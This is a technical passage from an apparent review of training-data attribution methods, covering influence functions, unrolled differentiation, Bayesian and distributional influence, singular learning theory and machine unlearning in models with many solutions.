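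This is good evidence that influence estimates pick up themes as well as wording, but it isn't evidence that the model would have responded differently if the developers had left those passages out. Many other passages in the training text may share the same theme, and the influence formula doesn't account for whether they could replace the missing ones.

Researchers now largely accept the 2022 argument. Dixon and colleagues state that the classical formula is undefined when the optimum is not unique, and they interpret their own scores through the proximal Bregman response function. They use the scores to find the texts that best express a concept such as toxicity, then shift a language model's internal activity towards or away from that concept. This worked better than existing methods of the same kind. Such a method needs scores that identify relevant texts, and it involves no prediction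 about retraining.

### How quickly do the predictions fade?

If influence estimates describe small changes near the current weights, they should be most accurate for the first few steps of further training. Schioppa and colleagues tested this. They handled a singular Hessian by holding the weights fixed along the flat directions and applying the usual theorem to the rest, which gives the same result as using the pseudoinverse. They then examined how far two training runs drift apart when one uses a slightly altered loss.

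If S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, they prove that the distance between the weights of the two runs is at most

C ε S (1 + e^(2AS))

where C measures how strongly the alteration changes the gradient, and A limits how fast the loss and its gradient can change with the weights. The exponential matters because a first-order estimate assumes that the distance stays proportional to ε.

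An upper bound can be far larger than the actual distance, so they measured the distance for BERT, a language model, and a ResNet image classifier. They gave 16 training examples extra weight and kept the order of the data and all other random choices the same. The distance grew exponentially in both networks, quickly at first and then more slowly. For BERT, the fitted growth rate in the slower phase was between 30 and 130. At a rate of 30, the distance grows twentyfold each time the sum of the learning rates increases by 0.1.

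The predictions also became less accurate with further training. Schioppa and colleagues reduced the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and tracked the losses on 16 test examples as training continued. For BERT, the correlation between these losses and the influence scores was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was lower from the start and declined steadily.

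They proposed using the scores within this short window. To correct a wrong prediction, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the test example's correct label, and trained for at most 50 more steps. With BERT, this worked far better than relabelling random examples that had the same label as the wrong prediction. With the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2%.

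### Differentiating through the training run

Instead of asking how a minimum moves, we can ask how the final weights move, whatever they are. This is unrolled differentiation. Training is a sequence of steps, and each step is a formula that we can differentiate. Suppose we reduce the weight of example k by a fraction ε throughout training, and let vₜ be the resulting rate of change of the weights at step t. The initial weights do not depend on ε, so v₀ = 0. After that,

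vₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ) vₜ + (ηₜ/B) ∇ℓₖ(wₜ)

where B is the number of examples in the batch, Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch loss, and the last term appears only when example k is in the batch.

As in gradient flow, each step adds a new push from example k, while positive curvature shrinks the effect of earlier pushes and flat directions preserve it. In a direction with curvature σ, each step at learning rate η multiplies the earlier effect by 1 − ησ. The effect therefore grows if σ is negative, which is one way two runs can diverge exponentially. Schioppa and colleagues report a curvature of about −5 for their ResNet. If that persisted for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, it would multiply an early effect by about 130.

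The recursion does not require a minimum, unique or not. It also accounts for the initial weights, the learning rates and the order of the data, which together determine the movement u along the solution set.

This calculation takes a lot of compute or memory. The recursion runs forwards alongside training and needs little memory, but it covers only one training example at a time. We can cover all the training examples at once by starting from the gradient of a single measurement at the final weights and working backwards, but that requires the weights at every step. For a model with a billion weights, stored at four bytes each, saving the weights for 10,000 steps takes 40 terabytes. When Bae and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, the largest model to which anyone had applied exact unrolling had about 300,000 weights.

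### SOURCE

That 2024 paper introduced SOURCE, an approximate form of unrolling that needs only a few saved copies of the weights. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. The formula for a single segment, used in an earlier section, behaves like damping with γ = 1/(ηT) for T steps at learning rate η. The damping constant therefore comes from the length of training, and researchers don't have to tune it by hand.

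Using several segments makes it possible to follow what happens to an effect later in training. A segment of K steps with learning rate η multiplies any earlier effect by

e^(−ηKσ)

in a direction with curvature σ. Suppose a second stage of training lasts 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. If σ = 0.1, the factor is 0.000045, so the second stage erases the effect of the first. If σ = 0.001, the factor is 0.90 and most of the effect survives. Flat directions therefore preserve a record of early training data that curved directions lose.

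Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining, and computing the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. They averaged the retrained models' results over several random seeds. Using six saved copies of the model from one training run, which they split into three segments, SOURCE beat the ordinary influence formula and the other methods they compared on regression, image and text tasks. The largest model had 120 million weights.

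SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the single-minimum view is least plausible. One example was networks trained for only three passes through partly mislabelled data. Another was networks trained on one dataset and then a second, where the question concerned examples from the first. The influence formula cannot separate these stages, so it had to be applied to both datasets combined. All methods did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example, as one would expect if noise dominates such small effects. SOURCE also takes more computation than the influence formula, roughly in proportion to the number of saved copies.

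### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative exactly. Earlier methods aimed to predict the average result of retraining with new random seeds, so no prediction for a single run could be perfect. *MAGIC* instead fixes the initial weights, data order and every other random choice, and predicts how this particular model would have turned out on different data. The final weights are then a definite function of the data, even if there are infinitely many solutions.

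To avoid storing every step, they use an algorithm from Engstrom and colleagues' *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025). It saves a few states of the training run and recomputes the others from the nearest saved state when the backward pass needs them. The number of states in memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Engstrom and colleagues applied it to models with up to 2 billion weights.

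The predictions are much better than those of earlier methods. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training images from CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses was 0.96 for a ResNet-9, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion weights, on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predicted losses were also the right size, while those from earlier methods were off by orders of magnitude.

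These results change the conclusion to draw from the 2020 dispute. A first-order estimate can predict cold-start retraining of a deep network if it differentiates through the training run and the random choices stay fixed. The formula evaluated at the final weights, however, performs poorly. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the older methods are not meant to predict a single run with fixed random choices.

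Two differences explain why these results are compatible with the exponential drift that Schioppa and colleagues measured. First, the influence scores that faded were computed once, at the start of further training, and did not account for later steps. Second, Ilyas and Engstrom consider only smooth training procedures, in which a small change to the weight of an example changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. One shortcut is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the initial weights, but the derivative then misses the effect of the data used in those steps.

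Accuracy also falls as the share of training data removed grows towards 20%, because the method approximates a curved response with a straight line. And each measurement requires its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 test image, that is about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, but thousands of images require thousands of passes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the derivatives for many measurements at once. Researchers also use the method in practice, for example to choose demonstrations for robots that learn by imitation (*GUILD*, 2026).

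### What remains of the derivative after long training

The recursion and the influence formula look very different, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that they are closely related in the limit of long training. Along one direction with curvature σ, a small-step version of the recursion is

dv/dt = −σv + g

where g is the pull of example k. If σ is positive, v settles at g/σ, which is the influence formula. If σ and g are both zero, nothing changes v any more, and it keeps whatever value it acquired earlier. If σ is zero and g is not, v grows forever.

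The theorem extends this to stochastic gradient descent on a network. If training approaches local minima, then vₜ approaches the set of vectors of the form

H†∇ℓₖ(ŵ) + u, with Hu = 0

The loss need not be convex, and the minimum need not be unique or isolated. The theorem does not determine u, which depends on the whole history of training and may not converge.

The proof rests on six assumptions:

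- The Hessian and the gradient of example k are bounded and do not change abruptly with the weights.
- The learning rates shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.
- The weights and vₜ stay bounded.
- At every local minimum, the gradient of example k has no component along the flat directions.
- The nonzero curvatures at the minima stay above some fixed positive value.
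- Near the minima, gradient flow converges uniformly, and fast enough that its distance from the end point adds up to a finite total over time.

These conditions are much weaker than strong convexity, but real training can violate several of them. ReLU networks have abrupt changes in their gradients. Training with cross-entropy and no weight decay makes a classifier's weights grow without limit once it separates its training data. Lanzillotta and Hofmann's digit networks had nonzero curvatures spread over many orders of magnitude, and v approaches g/σ slowly when the curvature σ is small. With a curvature of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, v needs about 100,000 steps to cover 63% of the distance.

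Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the theorem on UCI Concrete, a dataset for predicting the strength of concrete. As training went on, the correlation between the changes predicted by unrolling and by the influence formula rose to about 90%, with better agreement at smaller learning rates. They also split the gradient of each measurement into its curved and flat components and found that the flat component was tiny. They concluded that u hardly matters for measurements like these.

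This is encouraging for the influence formula, but it comes from one small regression task. The correlation is between two predictions, and neither was compared with retraining. The vector u contributes ∇mᵀu to a measurement, so a small flat component of ∇m keeps that contribution small only if u is not correspondingly large. The network also had some training error left. If it had fitted every example exactly, every influence estimate would have been zero and the correlation would have been undefined.

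### What happens at an exact fit?

When the network fits example k exactly, ∇ℓₖ(ŵ) = 0. The assumption about flat directions then holds automatically, and the influence formula's term is zero. The theorem reduces to vₜ approaching some u with Hu = 0, so the derivative's limit lies entirely in the part that the influence formula neglects.

In linear models even that part is zero. We can check this by training the two-weight model from (0, 0) on its one example, with a learning rate of 0.1. The table compares the straight-line prediction from unrolling with the true effect of deleting the example on the prediction at input (1, 0):

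| Steps | Prediction at (1, 0) | Effect of deletion predicted by unrolling | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | −0.200 | −0.200 |
| 5 | 0.672 | −0.410 | −0.672 |
| 10 | 0.893 | −0.268 | −0.893 |
| 20 | 0.988 | −0.058 | −0.988 |
| 50 | 1.000 | −0.0002 | −1.000 |

The derivative is exact at every step, but it describes the effect of slightly reducing the example's weight, and such a reduction hardly matters late in training. This case is extreme because the example is the entire dataset, but the same thing can happen in a large dataset when an unusual example is the only one that constrains some direction of the weights. MAGIC would have the same limitation, because it also uses the derivative at full weight.

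In nonlinear models, u can be different from zero. Consider a model with weights a, b and c that predicts

a·x₁ + (b + a·c)·x₂ + c·x₃

and train it by gradient flow from (0, 0, 0) on two examples, one with input (1, 0, 0) and target 1, the other with input (0, 1, 0) and target 1. An exact fit requires a = 1 and b + c = 1, which leaves a line of solutions. The prediction at input (0, 0, 1) is c, so it differs between them.

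With equal weights on the two examples, c ends at about 0.28. If we halve the weight of the first example, the model still fits both exactly, but c ends at about 0.20. The first example matters because c grows only in proportion to a, and a grows more slowly when that example has less weight. The influence formula gives zero for this reweighting at every solution, with or without damping. Unrolling would capture the effect, because the whole response lies along the flat direction. If we delete the first example, a and c both stay at zero.

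Real networks usually stop slightly short of an exact fit, so the influence formula gives small scores instead of zeros. With squared error, the gradient of an example's loss is its remaining error times the gradient of the output, so two examples with the same output gradient get scores in proportion to their remaining errors. A ranking by influence can therefore partly reflect which examples the network has not finished fitting. An example that it learned perfectly early in training will rank near the bottom, however much it shaped the weights.

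## What changes if the outcome of training is treated as a random draw?

When many solutions fit the data equally well, random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples help determine which one training reaches. Removing an example can therefore have a different effect for each set of random choices. Across all these choices, each dataset determines a probability distribution over trained models. Someone who cares about future training runs, rather than one finished model, can study how removing an example changes that distribution.

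### Distributional influence

Mlodozeniec and colleagues call this approach distributional training data attribution. Let X be a measurement of a model trained on the full dataset with random seeds, and let Y be the same measurement when training leaves out example k. The distributional influence of example k is a measure of how much the distributions of X and Y differ. They suggest three such measures:

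- the shift in the mean, E(X) − E(Y)
- the increase in variance, Var(Y) − Var(X)
- the Wasserstein distance between X and Y

The Wasserstein distance between X and Y is the square root of the smallest average squared gap that any pairing of their values can give. When X and Y are single numbers, the best pairing matches their values in order of size. The distance responds to changes in the mean, spread and shape of the distributions.

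In the two-weight model, an example can change the spread of a prediction without changing its mean. Suppose the only training example has input (1, 1) and target 0, and both initial weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Gradient descent preserves a − b and brings a + b to 0, so the trained prediction at (1, 0) is (a₀ − b₀)/2, which has mean 0 and variance ½. Without the example, the prediction is a₀, with mean 0 and variance 1. Deleting the example therefore doubles the variance, and the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is 0.29. With the original target of 2, the same deletion also lowers the mean from 1 to 0, and the distance is 1.04.

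These answers are definite even though the solutions form a line, because the distribution of initial weights takes the place of a selection rule. They also depend on that distribution, so if the initial weights had half the standard deviation, deletion would raise the variance by ⅛ instead of ½.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a regression with one input variable. Removing training point x₃₀ shifted the mean prediction at a test input more than removing any other point did. Removing x₃₁ shifted the mean only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs, which gave x₃₁ the largest Wasserstein distance. Someone who ranked the points by mean shift would have missed how much x₃₁ kept predictions consistent between runs.

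They also looked for handwritten digits whose removal would reduce the variance of a measurement while hardly changing its mean. Retraining without those digits did reduce the variance, so removing data can also make runs agree more.

To see how often the measures disagree, they removed a random tenth of the data from a concrete-strength dataset and from the digits, repeating this twenty times for each. They trained 50 networks on each reduced dataset and ranked the twenty removals by each measure. On average over test inputs, the two removals with the largest mean shift overlapped by 47% (concrete) and 54% (digits) with the two that had the largest Wasserstein distance. The overlap with the two largest increases in variance was only 8% and 11%, about the 10% expected from unrelated rankings. Noise may explain part of this low overlap, since a variance estimated from 50 runs typically has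 an error of about 20%. Of the attribution methods they tested, only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance well.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a group of examples only by how much the entropy of a prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, rises when training leaves the group out. To compute this, the paper replaces the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model built from the network's gradients. In that model, the uncertainty depends on the training examples' inputs but not on their labels. The same is true in the two-weight model, where deletion raises the variance by ½ whatever the target is. Such a score can be used to identify the examples that made a prediction more certain, but not to determine whether they raised or lowered the predicted value.

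### Noise in leave-one-out tests

The distributional view also changes how to interpret failed leave-one-out tests. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out retraining is noisy rather than meaningless, because the predictions described in the previous section matched retraining well after averaging over hundreds of seeds.

Suppose a measurement varies between runs with standard deviation σ, and removing an example from the dataset shifts its mean by δ. With K runs on the dataset with the example and K on the dataset without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/K). For the shift to be twice this error, K must be 8(σ/δ)². If δ is a tenth of σ, that takes 800 runs on each dataset.

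The linear datamodelling score (LDS) reduces this problem by changing more of the data at once. The researcher draws many random subsets of the training data, retrains on each, and records the measurement, usually averaged over several seeds. The attribution method predicts each result by adding up its scores for the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the LDS therefore tests only predictions of the mean. They recommend also ranking subsets by Wasserstein distance, which needs almost no extra computation.

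Another way to remove the noise is to fix every random choice, as MAGIC does. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) follows this approach, resuming its retraining checks from a stored optimiser state with the data in the same order. But the results apply only to that one set of random choices.

For some methods and purposes, averaging scores over seeds can work better than using separate scores for each seed. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to choose 5,000 images to drop from CIFAR-10 before training a vision transformer. Dropping the images that looked most harmful on average across ten seeds raised accuracy more than making a separate choice for each seed. Part of the benefit may come from averaging out errors in the scores.

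### Moving a whole distribution with the influence formula

If the influence formula could turn draws from the original distribution into draws from the new one, nobody would have to retrain. Mlodozeniec and colleagues study this possibility with a Boltzmann distribution, which gives the weights w a probability density proportional to

exp(−β(L(w) − ε ℓₖ(w)))

The number β is the inverse temperature, so at low temperature β is large and nearly all the probability lies close to the lowest loss. The model is plausible because stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to every gradient step, settles into this distribution.

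We can move each draw w made at ε = 0 by εr(w), where the rule r assigns a displacement to every w. By the theorem, in the low-temperature limit and for small ε, no bounded and smooth rule brings the draws closer to the new distribution than the influence function with a pseudoinverse does.

The theorem assumes that example k has the same loss at every solution. In the two-weight model, with the weights kept in a bounded region so that the distribution exists, suppose two training examples share the input (1, 1) but have targets 1 and 3. Every solution has a + b = 2 and a loss of ½ on each example, so the assumption holds. Reweighting one example moves this line of solutions, and the influence formula moves every draw with it, correct to first order. The assumption also holds if the model fits its only example exactly, but the formula then leaves every draw unchanged.

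The assumption fails when we add an example with input (1, 0) and target 0, because its loss ½a² varies along the line. However small the example's weight, the low-temperature distribution collapses onto (0, 2), which a displacement proportional to ε cannot reproduce. The assumption can fail even for an example already in the training data if the network does not fit all its data, because two solutions with the same total loss may have different losses on individual examples.

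The theorem's measure of closeness limits it further. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, divided by β. In the limit, this leaves only the average amount by which the altered loss at the moved weights exceeds its minimum. Two distributions on the same solution set then count as equally close, however differently they spread probability along it. Adding a movement u along the set changes nothing at order ε², the order at which the proof compares rules. So this theorem, like the convergence theorem for unrolled differentiation, leaves u undetermined.

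### An influence function without a Hessian

At temperatures above zero, there is an exact formula for how an average responds to reweighting an example. Kreer, Wu and colleagues, in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, apply it to neural networks. They start from a density proportional to

π(w) exp(−Σᵢ sᵢℓᵢ(w))

where sᵢ is the weight of example i, normally 1, and π is a prior, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data. If each loss is a negative log-probability, this is the posterior distribution of Bayesian statistics.

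The average of a measurement m is the integral of m times this expression, divided by the integral of the expression alone. Differentiating the numerator with respect to sₖ contributes −E[mℓₖ], and differentiating the denominator contributes E[m]E[ℓₖ]. Together they give

dE[m]/dsₖ = −(E[mℓₖ] − E[m]E[ℓₖ]) = −Cov(m, ℓₖ)

The Bayesian influence function measures how the average of a quantity m over the distribution of trained networks changes when a training example is given more weight. The extra weight shifts probability towards parameters that fit the example well, so the average rises if m tends to be high at those parameters. The formula involves no matrix inverse, so it still works when the loss has flat directions, as long as the prior ensures that the distribution can be normalized.

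We can check the formula on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 from the first section. With a flat prior, the posterior for w is normal, with mean 4 and variance ¼. At the mean, the loss on the 10 has slope −6, so its covariance with w is −6 × ¼ = −1.5. The formula predicts that removing the 10 changes the average w by −1.5, the same as the classical influence function.

If the model has one minimum with an invertible Hessian, the posterior becomes a narrow normal distribution as the data grow. The leading term of the covariance of m and ℓₖ is then the classical formula. The next term depends on the curvatures of m and ℓₖ and describes how reweighting changes the width of the distribution.

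### Sampling around one trained model

Nobody can sample the full posterior of a large network. Kreer and colleagues therefore replace the prior with a pull towards the trained weights ŵ, which gives a density proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − ŵ‖²)

Here n is the number of training examples and L is their average loss. The pull has the same effect as damping, and the leading term of the localised covariance is the damped influence formula.

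They sample this distribution with SGLD, starting at ŵ. Each step has the form

w ← w − (η/2)(nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − ŵ)) + random noise of variance η

where a small batch of examples supplies the gradient. At every draw, they record the loss on each training example and each test example. The covariances between these lists are the influence scores.

Sampling with SGLD is simple to program and works for any differentiable network, but the usual guarantees that it samples correctly may not hold when the loss has flat directions. *From Global to Local* (2025) offers a benchmark for comparing such samplers. Researchers also have no settled way to choose β and γ, which are part of the definition of the score as well as settings of the sampler.

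### Comparison with EK-FAC

The main alternative is EK-FAC, an approximation that makes the classical formula practical to compute in large networks. It ignores interactions between layers, so the Gauss–Newton matrix splits into one block per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates the block by a Kronecker product of two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. A Kronecker product multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other, and its inverse is the Kronecker product of the two inverses, so only the small matrices have to be inverted. EK-FAC then keeps the product's eigenvectors but re-estimates the curvature along each one.

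The predicted changes can have roughly the right order but be far too large or too small. An ordinary LDS does not detect this, because it compares only rankings. Mlodozeniec and colleagues correct the scale by multiplying the approximate inverse Hessian by a single number, chosen so that multiplying a vector by the true Hessian and then by the scaled inverse gives a result close to the original vector.

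Kreer and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-9 with about 2 million weights and 100 retrained models. The localised Bayesian scores matched EK-FAC within the margin of error, doing slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones, but EK-FAC was about five times faster. Both methods beat TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection, and GradSim, the plain dot product of two examples' gradients.

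The LDS varied considerably when they repeated the whole experiment with new seeds. They suggest that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples. Their printed definition of the LDS also correlates predicted and actual losses across test images within each subset, while the usual definition correlates them across subsets for each image. If the experiments follow the printed definition, a method could score well by predicting which images are hard.

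The score also depends on the settings. With nβ = 200 and γ = 10,000, the pull towards the trained weights outweighs the data in every direction where the average loss has curvature below 50, so the score in those directions depends mainly on γ.

On language models, the Bayesian method did worse than EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts:

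| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| GradSim | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Localised Bayesian influence | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The Bayesian figure is the best result from a wide search over settings, and a method that ignores curvature still did better. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the sampler and expect better samplers to close it, but they have not yet shown this.

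The advantage of the Bayesian method is its speed on large models when there are few queries. In a test that scored 400 training sequences against 18 queries, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for the largest Pythia models. EK-FAC spends most of its time fitting an approximation that can be reused for later queries. Retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so the test compared the methods' speed but not their accuracy. Individual scores looked sensible in Pythia-2.8B, where they linked words to their translations and synonyms.

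### The one-point example again

In the two-weight model, the localised method does not recover the effect of retraining from scratch. The model's only training example has input (1, 1) and target 2, and training has ended at weights (1, 1). The localised distribution is symmetric about these weights, so (1 + x, 1 + y) and (1 − x, 1 − y) are equally likely. The example's loss is ½(x + y)² at both points, while the prediction for input (1, 0) is 1 + x at the first and 1 − x at the second. Each pair's contributions to the covariance between loss and prediction cancel, so the covariance is exactly zero for any β and γ. Deleting the example and retraining by gradient descent from (0, 0) changes the prediction from 1 to 0.

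Even if we remove the example completely, the localised distribution stays centred at (1, 1), because the pull is towards the end point of training instead of its starting point. The average prediction is therefore still 1, so the straight-line approximation does not cause this result.

If we centre a weak pull at the initial weights (0, 0) instead, it acts like weak weight decay. Removing the example completely then lowers the average prediction by nearly the right amount. The covariance badly underestimates this drop, as the influence formula did under weak weight decay.

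The localised score is nonzero for some measurements. For the test loss ½a², with γ = 0.01, nβ = 1 and the pull centred at (1, 1), it predicts that deletion raises the average by 0.12, because the sampled parameters spread out more when the example has less weight. The score therefore describes the width of the sampling distribution, even though the trained model is a single point.

### How volume decides between solutions

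A localised sampler stays near one solution, but in a distribution over all weights, probability can also move from one region to another. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how this happens in models whose weights are not unique or whose loss has flat directions.

The central quantity in singular learning theory is the learning coefficient λ, which measures how quickly the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the fit is required to be better. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε approaches zero. Suppose a model has two weights and its loss grows as the squared distance from the nearest solution. Around an isolated solution, the near-optimal weights form a disc of radius about √ε, whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. Around a line segment of solutions, they form a strip of width about √ε, whose area is roughly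 proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. In such simple cases, each direction in which the loss curves upward adds ½ to λ, and each flat direction adds nothing.

For two regions A and B, with lowest losses L_A and L_B, the logarithm of the odds is approximately

ln(P(A)/P(B)) ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) ln n

as Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, explain. If both regions fit equally well, the one with the smaller λ wins as n grows. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) uses a line and a point to make the same argument. Both match the data perfectly, but the probability concentrates on the line because more of the weights near it almost fit.

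With 10,000 examples, the line in our illustration is favoured over the point by about 100 to 1, ignoring constant factors. Suppose we add one example that has probability close to 1 under models near the point and 0.01 under models near the line. This shifts the odds by a factor of 100 towards the point, so the two regions become equally likely. After a second such example, the point is favoured by 100 to 1. Influence formulas applied at either solution miss this change because it can happen without either solution moving.

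A larger dataset alone can also shift the balance. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) describes how a wrong solution with a small λ can dominate when n is small or moderate, before a correct one takes over at larger n.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, split the Bayesian influence accordingly. Part of the covariance comes from variation within each region. The rest comes from differences between them and equals

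P(A) P(B) × (difference in average ℓₖ) × (difference in average m)

In the illustration, the average loss on the new example differs by about 4.6 between the regions. If a test loss differs by 2 between them, the between-region part of the influence is 2.3 when the regions are equally likely, but only 0.09 when the odds are 100 to 1. Influence should therefore peak while the model is changing from one kind of solution to another. The localised method captures the between-region part only if its sampler crosses between the regions.

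### Susceptibilities and influence during training

The covariance formula also applies to changes in the data distribution as a whole. *Structural Inference* (2025) defines a susceptibility as the rate at which the posterior average of a measurement changes when the data distribution shifts slightly. The measurement can describe the model's internal structure, such as how much the loss varies when only one attention head's weights vary. The term comes from physics, where it describes how a material responds to a field. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) found that in mixture models, factorised regressions and small networks, susceptibilities peaked when the posterior fluctuated between competing configurations. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies susceptibilities to networks trained on physical data.

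Wang and Murfet use susceptibilities in reverse, to choose data that will lead to a desired solution. They trained transformers to classify strings of brackets. A model could fit all the training data either by checking that the brackets nest properly or by checking only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. They estimated how each example affected the learning coefficient of each solution, then reweighted the data to make the unwanted solution less favourable. The share of retrained models that used each solution shifted as predicted.

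This directly tests an effect on the distribution of trained models, but it does not isolate the reason for the effect. The examples that mattered most were "almost nested" or "almost equal", and emphasising such borderline cases might change training for reasons unrelated to volume. In a language model with 3 million weights, the same approach sped up or delayed the formation of a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses susceptibilities to reduce biases in reward models.

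Lee and colleagues measured influence throughout the training of a network with two linear layers that learned the properties of animals and plants. Giving "dog" more weight improved the network's performance on "sparrow" while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but worsened it once the network began to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without one example gave a similar pattern over time. When they left an example out for only part of training, the effect was largest during the period when that example's Bayesian influence peaked.

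Damped classical influence functions showed the same changes in this network. The experiment is therefore better evidence that influence depends on when a model sees an example than that a posterior distribution explains this dependence. Lee and colleagues also found abrupt changes in language models near known stages of learning. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) warns against comparing absolute scores from different checkpoints, because the localised distribution changes when the weights do.

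### Do optimisers sample from these distributions?

Ordinary training differs from posterior sampling. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) contrasts susceptibilities, which are averages around the current weights, with what a network does when training continues. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and the posterior is a hypothesis. One reason to doubt it is that SGD stops at an exact fit, because the noise from sampling examples disappears there, whereas SGLD keeps moving along the solution set.

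The correspondence is exact, however, for a linear model whose initial weights come from a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. Gradient descent to an exact fit then produces the same distribution as conditioning that prior on the data. In the two-weight model with target 2, both give a prediction at (1, 0) with mean 1 and variance ½, and without the example both give mean 0 and variance 1. One can therefore predict the whole effect of cold-start retraining by comparing the posteriors with and without the example, but not by extrapolating from a covariance. If the learning rate for a is three times the rate for b, training gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.625, which no longer match the posterior.

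The evidence for networks is partial. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) sorted solutions into clusters and compared how often each cluster appeared under SGD and under an approximate posterior. SGD tended to reach solutions with low learning coefficients, as the theory predicts, but its most frequent cluster differed from the posterior's. The two agreed almost entirely after an adjustment with one tunable parameter, which is weaker support than agreement without a tunable parameter would be.

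Researchers can also judge the method by its predictions alone, whether or not SGD samples from a posterior. The shifts in the bracket experiment support the method, while the Pythia-14M result is evidence against the current localised estimator. Neither result shows how well a posterior describes the pretraining of a large language model. Testing that is much harder because it would require many full training runs.

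## Can data be removed from a model that has many solutions?

The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and a company may receive an erasure request after it has trained a model on the data. Machine unlearning tries to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples, called the forget set. The remaining training examples are the retain set. Retraining a large model on the retain set takes too much computation, so researchers look for ways to change the existing weights that need less.

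Judging an unlearning method that takes less compute than retraining requires defining the correct result. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) describes training as a map from a dataset to one set of weights and takes the retrained model as the target. If the loss has a single minimum, that target is the minimiser of the loss on the retain set. This definition doesn't work for an overparameterised model. The original model fits every example exactly, so it already minimises the loss on the retain set, and leaving it unchanged would satisfy any deletion request.

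Block and colleagues use linear regression to show that leaving a model unchanged when training data is deleted can leak information. Suppose the two-weight model starts at (0, 0) and trains on the example at (1, 1) with target 2 and the example at (1, 0) with target 0. It ends at (0, 2), which still fits the first example after we delete the second. Training on the first example alone would have ended at (1, 1), so anyone who knows the starting weights can tell that the model was also trained on other data.

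### Why loss gradients leave only noise

Many unlearning methods lower the loss on the retain set, raise it on the forget set, or do both. Block and colleagues write one update of such a method as

new weights = ŵ − P∇L_retain(ŵ) + Q∇L_forget(ŵ) + ξ

where ξ is random noise with mean zero. The matrices P and Q are positive semidefinite and can rescale the gradients, as an inverse Hessian does in the influence function. Their theorem is that if the model interpolates all its training data, the update reduces to ŵ + ξ.

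The proof uses the fact that every example's loss gradient is zero at an exact fit, which is also why the influence formula gave zero for a deletion. The average gradients over the retain set and the forget set are therefore zero too, and they remain zero when multiplied by P and Q.

Gradient ascent on the forget set still fails when a network stops slightly short of an exact fit, as real networks usually do. In the two-weight model with only the example at (1, 1), suppose a + b is 2.001 instead of 2. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step of ascent multiplies the error by 1.2, so after 50 steps the prediction at (1, 0) has risen from 1 to about 5.6. If a + b had been 1.999, the prediction would have fallen to about −3.6. Retraining from weights of (0, 0) without the example gives a prediction of 0. The direction of the change depends on the sign of the leftover error, which is unrelated to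 the example's effect on training.

### The simplest model that fits the retained data

Block and colleagues instead propose targeting the model with the lowest value of some complexity measure R, such as the norm of the weights, among all those that minimise the loss on the retain set. When this model is unique, it depends only on the retained data and R, so it cannot reveal anything about the deleted examples.

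Finding it directly would amount to retraining. Their method instead starts from ŵ and looks for a change Δ that keeps the model's outputs on the retained examples the same to first order:

∇f(ŵ, xᵢ)ᵀΔ = 0 for every retained input xᵢ

These are gradients of the model's output, not its loss, so they do not vanish when the model fits the data exactly. The condition is exact for a linear model. In the example above, the retained output has gradient (1, 1), and the shortest weight vector reachable from (0, 2) without changing that output is (1, 1). Retraining from (0, 0) gives the same weights.

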